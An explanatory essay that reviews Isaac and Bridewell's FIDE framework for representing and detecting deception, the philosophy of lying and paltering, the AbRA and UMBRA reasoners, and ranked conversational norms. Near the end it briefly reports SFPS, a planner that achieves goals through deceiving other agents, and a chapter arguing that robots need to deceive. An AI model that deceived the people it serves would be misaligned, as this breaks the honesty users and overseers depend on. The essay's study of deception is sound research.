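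Cases in which there seems to be nobody to deceive are harder for Bridewell and Isaac. In *What does it take to tell a lie?*, Viebahn discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Carson. Bill saw Bob commit a murder, and he knows that the investigator has clear video evidence that he saw it. Bob has threatened to kill Bill unless he denies seeing any murder, so Bill denies it. Most philosophers in the debate think Bill is lying. Yet he cannot rationally intend to convince the investigator, because he knows that is impossible, and he speaks only to save his life. According to Viebahn, examples like this have caused a considerable shift over the past two decades towards the view that lying does not require an intention to deceive.

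The main argument for keeping the requirement is that it explains what is normally wrong with lying. Fallis (2015), who rejects the requirement, reports that Jennifer Lackey calls the separation of lying from deception "an unhappy divorce" for this reason. The intention also helps separate lies from irony, jokes and acting, in which people say things they do not believe without trying to convince anyone. Lackey deals with cases like Bill's by counting concealing information as deceptive. Fallis replies that such lies are not deceptive in any plausible sense.

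Others argue that the intended victim may be an institution. In another of Carson's examples, a student denies cheating to a dean who has proof of it but punishes only students who confess. The dean knows the truth, but the university has to proceed as though the student were innocent. *Bald-faced lying to institutions* responds that this argument shows an intention to deceive in only some of these cases.

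For Isaac and Bridewell, a lie requires that the speaker contradict what he believes and have a goal that defeats T. That goal may be to deceive the hearer, but it may also be to deceive the FBI or to stay alive. In their later article, Bridewell and Isaac write that this account "slices through much of the standard debate", and for the investigator's purposes it does. He needs to know that Bill is not saying what he believes, and that the reason is fear. Whether Bill's denial counts as a lie makes no difference to what the investigator should do next.

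If the account is used to define lying, however, it implies that Bill is lying, as opponents of the traditional definition think, because his goal of staying alive defeats T. Like their view, it also has difficulty with irony. Suppose Pratt thinks Smith is hopeless and calls him a genius to get a laugh. Pratt does not believe what he says, and his goal of being funny has outranked T, so he meets both conditions for lying. Exempting speakers who know that the hearer sees through them would not help, because that would exempt Bill as well.

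Philosophers who want to count Bill, but not the ironist, as a liar usually add a condition about what the speaker is doing with the words. Carson requires the speaker to vouch for the statement's truth, and Andreas Stokke requires the speaker to propose that everyone accept the statement for the purposes of the conversation. FIDE has no equivalent of either condition.

### Where paltering does not fit

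Isaac and Bridewell argue that FIDE's features are "both necessary and sufficient" for a system to detect deception. But they argue for sufficiency only in representation. They show that someone who has already decided what Pratt is doing can write it down in FIDE, and they acknowledge that detection also needs a procedure for inference. Even for representation, they work through only three of the seven kinds in detail and leave the rest "as an exercise for the reader". This exercise is harder than it sounds, as applying their table to their own example of paltering shows.

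The term "paltering" comes from Schauer and Zeckhauser's *Paltering* (2009), which describes a palter as having the same intent and effect as a lie without being literally false. They imagine Zeckhauser, who plays tournament bridge, saying that he reached the finals of the World Pairs Championship but leaving out that 10% of pairs reach the finals and that his results are often worse.

At the water cooler, Pratt believes P but tells Jones that Smith flattered Bartleby (Q), which is true. He hopes Jones will infer not(P). The table has room for only one proposition, and it classifies Pratt as a liar because he believes P and has an ulterior motive. To count as a palterer, he would have to believe not(P), that is, really think Smith got the job through flattery and say so to cause trouble. He would then have an ulterior motive, but he would not be trying to mislead Jones about the promotion,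 because he would want Jones to believe what he believes himself. Isaac and Bridewell recognize that the example requires them to separate what Pratt's words mean from what he conveys with them, but their table does not do this.

The diagrams have the same problem. If Jones also believes Q, Pratt inherits it, and the rest of the model is identical to the one for lying, with Pratt believing P and wanting Jones to believe not(P). The cases differ only in what Pratt said. A new entry such as (B Jones (said Pratt Q)) could record this, but the system would also have to infer that mentioning the flattery suggests not(P).

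Bridewell and Isaac later illustrated the practical consequences of this distinction with a used-car salesman who says that a car's wheels are in great condition. If he is lying, the wheels are bad, but if he is paltering, they are fine and he is drawing attention away from some other fault. In that case, the buyer should look at the rest of the car.

It is not always clear whether implying something false counts as lying. Viebahn discusses a gardener with a terrible crop who says she has tomatoes coming out of her ears. Many philosophers consider this a lie, although her words do not literally mean that the crop was good. Weissman and Terkourafi gave ordinary speakers fifteen stories in which a character implied something they did not believe, and participants judged the character to be lying in only two. When Wiegmann repeated the study and made the intention to deceive explicit, participants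 rated nine of the fifteen clearly on the lying side of the scale. So even if FIDE recorded the speaker's words, it would also need a rule for deciding which implied claims count as lies, and people would disagree about that rule.

### Honest people who do not know

The table's category for honest ignorance also conflicts with FIDE's definition of an ulterior motive. When Pratt is fishing for information, ig(P) means that he is aware he does not know whether P is true. He violates T by asserting not(P) to learn what Jones thinks without admitting his ignorance. Under the formal definition, this goal defeats T, so it is an ulterior motive and Pratt is bullshitting. Isaac and Bridewell say that he has no ulterior motive because he cares about the truth. Caring about the truth is a reasonable way to separate him from a bullshitter, but defeat(X, T) expresses a different test.

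Isaac and Bridewell acknowledge that FIDE also cannot represent people who are unaware of their own ignorance. Suppose a panel scored the candidates for Smith's new job, and Pratt has never heard of the panel. If Jones knows about it, his model of Pratt inherits the belief that it existed. Jones could block this with a negation, but then the model would have Pratt believing that there was no panel. Using ig instead would make Pratt aware of not knowing whether there was one. Neither is right for someone who has never thought about the matter.

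The same gap affects the honest patient who asks for Vicodin without ever having thought about its ingredients. If he inherits the physician's knowledge of them, he seems to contradict himself knowingly, which makes his innocent request look more like a lie.

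## From representing deception to detecting it

The 2011 model describes how the physician's mind changes when she comes to suspect the patient. FIDE's diagrams each show only what Jones thinks at a single moment, and Isaac and Bridewell state that FIDE needs a separate inference procedure to get from one moment to the next. If Jones already thought that Pratt believed not(P), his diagram is the same before and after Pratt speaks. If he didn't, he has to change his model of Pratt, and FIDE has no rule for choosing among not(P), ig(P) and a hidden goal.

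The earlier paper doesn't supply the missing procedure either. In it, Bridewell and Isaac gave two conditions for suspicion and left the rest to an unspecified "belief revision routine". In 2014 they again treated particular inference rules as outside the paper's scope, but offered two questions, some shortcuts and a rough recipe.

### Two questions and some shortcuts

When a speaker contradicts something the hearer believes, the hearer needs to know whether the speaker has an ulterior motive and what the speaker believes about it. Evidence about one lets the hearer concentrate on the other. Suppose Jones knows that Pratt has the goal S of sowing strife at the office, and that S outranks the maxim of quality, T: (B Jones (G Pratt defeat(S, T))). Isaac and Bridewell say that Jones then knows Pratt is being deceptive and need only find out whether Pratt has evidence of favouritism. If Jones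 knows instead that Pratt was away last month and has no inside knowledge, he can focus on the motive, asking whether Pratt is fishing for information or bullshitting.

The wish to deceive can also serve a larger ambition, as it would if Pratt lied to Jones to set him against Smith and so get ahead. If Jones knows about the ambition, he may be able to infer the lie. If he notices the attempt to deceive him first, he may form a new goal of finding out Pratt's motive.

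Isaac and Bridewell think that a hearer can use context as a shortcut and often ignore misspeaking, ignorance and paltering. The beliefs of the speaker, Pratt, then determine whether he has an ulterior motive. He has one if he believes P or ig(P), but he is sincerely mistaken if he believes not(P). Sometimes the hearer can also treat lying as the default form of deception. Isaac and Bridewell suggest that bullshit may be as common as lies at the water cooler but is unlikely on the witness stand.

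These assumptions save work, but a hearer who rules out a category can no longer detect it. A car buyer who ignores paltering will check the wheels, see that they are as good as the salesman claimed, and trust him about the engine. Ignoring paltering would also be a mistake in a courtroom, where a witness who fears a perjury charge has good reason to mislead with true statements. Isaac and Bridewell don't explain how a program would recognize when each shortcut is safe.

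### The recipe at the water cooler

The recipe has six steps. Suppose Pratt is Jones's boss, and a reliable colleague has told Jones that Pratt likes to set people against each other, regardless of what is true.

1. **Leave out the categories that the context allows one to ignore.** Jones assumes that Pratt has not misspoken, is not fishing for information and is not paltering. That leaves false belief, lying, bullshit and pandering.
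2. **Decide how much detail the next action requires.** Jones has to decide whether to speak up for Smith at a staff meeting. He can ignore bullshit from his boss, but a lie might be a hint to keep quiet, so he needs to tell them apart.
3. **Check whether the situation fits a special rule.** Pandering has a distinctive pattern, in which Pratt thinks Jones wants him to believe not(P). Jones has never shown any envy of Smith, so he finds no match.
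4. **Ask whether the speaker has an ulterior motive.** The colleague's warning suggests that Pratt does. This eliminates false belief.
5. **Ask what the speaker believes about P.** Jones has no direct evidence.
6. **If this is still not enough to act on, posit whatever is missing and return to step 3.** Jones supposes that a boss would know why Smith was promoted, so he posits that Pratt believes P. On the second pass he concludes that Pratt is lying, and he can plan for the meeting.

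Isaac and Bridewell's most useful advice, in step 2, is to infer only as much about the speaker's deceptive behaviour as the next action requires. If Pratt were a peer whose remarks Jones could ignore, Jones could stop at step 4 without settling what Pratt believed. This limits both the computation and the number of guesses about another person's mind. However, the recipe covers only how specific Jones's conclusion must be, not how certain. Jones needs much more evidence to accuse Pratt of lying than to ignore his gossip, even if both decisions rest on the same classification.

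Step 5 also fits badly with default ascription. FIDE already treats Pratt as believing P, because he inherits the belief from Jones. Once Jones attributes a motive to Pratt, the default implies that Pratt is lying. If Jones attributes no motive, the default implies that Pratt misspoke, which Jones has already ruled out. Default ascription works well for claims nobody has questioned, but Pratt has just denied P, so Jones needs to find out whether Pratt believes it.

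In step 6, Jones could equally have guessed ig(P), on the grounds that his boss pays no attention to promotions, and the second pass would have ended in a verdict of bullshit. The recipe has no rule for choosing between these guesses or for treating a result more cautiously when it rests on one. It also has no step for asking Pratt how he knows. Isaac and Bridewell acknowledge that the recipe is far from a well-defined computational procedure and present it as a starting point.

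### AbRA, the reasoner the authors had in mind

A working version would need a program to carry out these inferences. Bridewell and Isaac expected deductive programs to do badly when beliefs conflict. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a physician who had accepted two incompatible claims could prove any claim about the patient. They conjectured that an abductive reasoner such as AbRA would handle such conflicts better. From past experience, they also thought that the reasoner would have to work directly inside the partitions and move between them as it reasoned.

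*A Computational Account of Everyday Abductive Inference* (Bridewell and Langley, 2011) describes AbRA, a program designed to make the quick, plausible inferences people make when they follow a story or a conversation. AbRA builds one explanation and extends it as facts arrive, whereas most earlier abductive programs searched through many competing explanations.

Their simplest example is about illness. AbRA receives the facts that Ann and Bob belong to the same project, that Ann has a fever and that Bob has a cough. One of its rules has five parts. The first is the conclusion that a person has flu, and the other four are conditions: the person has a symptom, that symptom is a fever, the person has another symptom, and that one is a cough. A similar rule links food poisoning to fever and vomiting, and another links lung cancer to a cough and yellow teeth. AbRA then works in cycles:

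- It picks one belief to focus on. It prefers recent beliefs and those that match few rules, since fewer options leave fewer ways to go wrong. Suppose it picks the belief that Ann has a symptom.
- It finds every rule with a part that matches. All three illnesses qualify.
- It scores each rule by coherence. A belief earns a point for each earlier step of the explanation that includes it, plus a bonus, here one point, if it was observed. The rule's score is the average over its parts. Two of the flu rule's five parts are observed facts about Ann, so it scores 2/5. Food poisoning also scores 2/5, and lung cancer 1/5.
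- It applies the best rule and adds whatever is missing as an assumption. If it chooses flu, it adds that Ann has flu and that she has a cough, although nobody has reported one.

To choose between flu and food poisoning, AbRA looks ahead for further connections. The flu rule includes a cough, which is already among the facts. Counting that match would raise flu to 3/5, while food poisoning would stay at 2/5 because nobody has reported vomiting. With this lookahead and the preference for beliefs that match few rules, AbRA reliably concluded that both Ann and Bob had flu. Earlier versions sometimes diagnosed the same person with several diseases.

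Bridewell and Langley tested the AbRA program on larger problems. One used 107 rules for understanding short stories, with about ten facts per story. Early versions confused events, for example by inferring that a man had stopped at a restaurant before robbing a liquor store, but the improved version gave plausible interpretations of several stories. In another test, AbRA had to work out the plan behind a series of actions, which resembles working out a speaker's motive from a series of remarks. This test used 50 rules and 100 cases. The figures below show how often AbRA identified the overall plan, beside published results for two methods based on probabilities.

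| Share of actions seen | AbRA | Markov logic | Bayesian abductive logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11% | 7% | 9% |
| 50% | 31% | 17% | 25% |
| 75% | 53% | 37% | 57% |
| 100% | 70% | 79% | 92% |

The comparison is rough, because the other two methods' results come from 1,000 cases and include credit for partly correct answers. The top row matters most for a suspicious listener, because Jones has heard only one remark and the physician three or four. Given a quarter of the actions, AbRA found the right plan about one time in nine, and the other methods did no better.

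Bridewell and Langley state that AbRA also could not detect a conflict between old beliefs and new facts, revise its beliefs to resolve one, or represent the beliefs, goals and intentions of other agents. The physician in the Vicodin example needs all three abilities.

Suppose someone extended AbRA to represent Pratt's beliefs and goals, and gave it two rules. One classifies a speaker as mistaken if he said something and believes it. The other classifies a speaker as lying if he said something, believes the opposite, and has a goal that defeats T. When Pratt speaks, his remark is the only observed fact. The rule for mistakes has three parts, counting its conclusion, so it scores 1/3. The rule for lying has four and scores 1/4, since a belief that Pratt inherits from Jones adds nothing to the score. AbRA therefore adopts the charitable explanation, that Pratt is mistaken, and assumes that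 he believes not(P).

The colleague then warns Jones about Pratt's taste for strife. This new fact matches the rule for lying, so AbRA applies that rule too. It now holds that Pratt is mistaken and that he is lying, that he believes not(P) and that he believes P, and it cannot detect the contradiction. If the warning had come before the remark, the rule for lying would have scored 2/4 against 1/3, and AbRA would have inferred first that Pratt was lying. Its conclusions about Pratt would therefore depend on whether Jones heard the remark or the warning first.

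AbRA did, however, store a justification for every inference, linking the new belief to those that supported it. With such a record, a physician could trace every belief that depends on the patient's word and move them all at once. Bridewell and Langley said they were working on the missing abilities.

### Later programs

Langley later developed UMBRA, another program that builds explanations step by step from observed behaviour and rules. In *Dialogue Understanding in a Logic of Action and Belief*, Gabaldon and Langley describe it as a system for understanding plans and dialogue. They restate its structures in the situation calculus, a classical logic for reasoning about change, to specify exactly what the program should infer. Neither deception paper has such a specification.

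UMBRA's developers also extended it to fables in which characters make honest mistakes or deceive one another. They separated knowledge about the particular story from general knowledge about social life, and let the program apply both inside nested beliefs. These additions helped in their experiments on fable-based scenarios. The extended program is much closer than AbRA to a working version of what Bridewell and Isaac proposed. But its task is easier than Jones's, because its input describes what the characters do and nobody is trying to mislead the reader. Jones has only Pratt's remark, which Pratt may have chosen to deceive him.

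Some of the same researchers also studied deception from the deceiver's side. In *Social Planning*, Pearce, Meadows and colleagues present SFPS, a problem solver whose plans achieve goals by changing what other agents think, sometimes through deception. They tested it on social scenarios of varying sophistication. A deceiver already knows its own motive and whether it believes what it is about to say, while a listener has to infer both, but the deceiver still has to predict what the listener will conclude from the statement.

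*Computing Social Behaviours Using Agent Models* cites the 2014 paper for a more general topic, listing it with work on theory of mind, the ability to understand that others have mental states different from one's own. Isaac and Bridewell took that part of FIDE largely from ViewGen. Their own contribution was the ulterior motive and its relation to truthfulness.

Large language models offer a different route, because nobody has to write their rules of inference by hand. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) describes these models' ability to infer hidden explanations of observed behaviour as poorly understood, and introduces a test of it called Elenchos. Answering either of Isaac and Bridewell's questions requires this kind of inference, because a listener cannot observe motives or beliefs.

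### From one norm to a ranked set

Bridewell and Isaac meanwhile changed what the listener has to infer. In their 2014 model, truthfulness was the only norm, and any ordinary goal that outranked it was an ulterior motive. In their 2018 posts, they added other standing norms, including politeness, brevity and relevance. A speaker ranks all the norms and looks for something to say that satisfies as many as possible. Deception proper occurs when a further goal ranks above the standing norms, as when a car salesman puts making the sale above telling the truth.

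Their example is a conversation between themselves. Will asks whether he is a great singer, and Alistair tells him he is the best. Will then auditions for *American Idol*, and the judges laugh until they cry. Either Alistair cannot tell good singing from bad, or he put being a supportive friend above being honest. If he otherwise shows good taste in music, the polite lie is the more coherent explanation.

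In the 2014 framework, Alistair's wish to be supportive defeats T and is therefore an ulterior motive, like the salesman's wish to sell the car. The later version can distinguish the two motives, because politeness is a norm that people expect each other to follow. This is an improvement, since few people would respond to a kind friend as they would to a dishonest salesman. But it also means, awkwardly, that on a strict reading Alistair has told a lie without engaging in deception proper, even though Will ended up in front of the judges because he believed it.

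Under the new account, the listener must also work out the speaker's ranking, and Will cannot do this from a single remark. Alistair could have said that he loves how much Will enjoys singing, which is polite and may well be true. Perhaps he avoided that answer because it dodges the question and he ranks relevance above truthfulness, or perhaps he didn't think of it. A program would need many remarks from the same speaker to tell these explanations apart, and Bridewell and Isaac give no method for learning a ranking.

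A program that can represent norms and the goals that override them can in principle use the same structure to decide when to deceive. Bridewell and Isaac took up this possibility in a 2017 chapter subtitled "Why Robots Need to Deceive (and How)", published in the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0*.

Bridewell and Isaac also applied ranked norms to political arguments. They think people in these arguments often mistake disagreements about norms for disagreements about facts, and the reverse. When American athletes knelt during the national anthem to draw attention to police use of force against minorities, many people replied that kneeling was unpatriotic. The protest raised factual questions about how often police use force and whether they show racial bias. The reply was about respect for the anthem, so it didn't answer those questions.

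In their other example, Andre complains at dinner that the liberal media have posted biased pictures of the crowd at the president's inauguration. Iman answers that the numbers show a smaller crowd than usual, and Andre tells her that those are her facts, not his. Under the 2014 scheme, if Andre is sincere, he has a false belief, and the right response is to offer evidence, which Iman has already done without success. Bridewell and Isaac suggest that Andre may be following norms such as preserving entrenched beliefs or standing by his political group. If giving up these norms would disrupt his beliefs more than rejecting one number, they consider it rational for him to reject the number. They recommend that Andre and Iman openly ask each other whether they want to share values, how their priorities differ, and where the conflict lies.

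This may well be better advice for a family dinner than quoting more statistics, but the size of the crowd does not depend on anyone's priorities. The diagnosis also makes deception harder to detect. In the original scheme, a listener could test for an ulterior motive by offering evidence, because a sincere but mistaken speaker had a reason to accept it and a liar or bullshitter did not. If loyalty to a group can also make a sincere speaker reject good evidence, the listener can no longer treat rejection as a sign of an ulterior motive.
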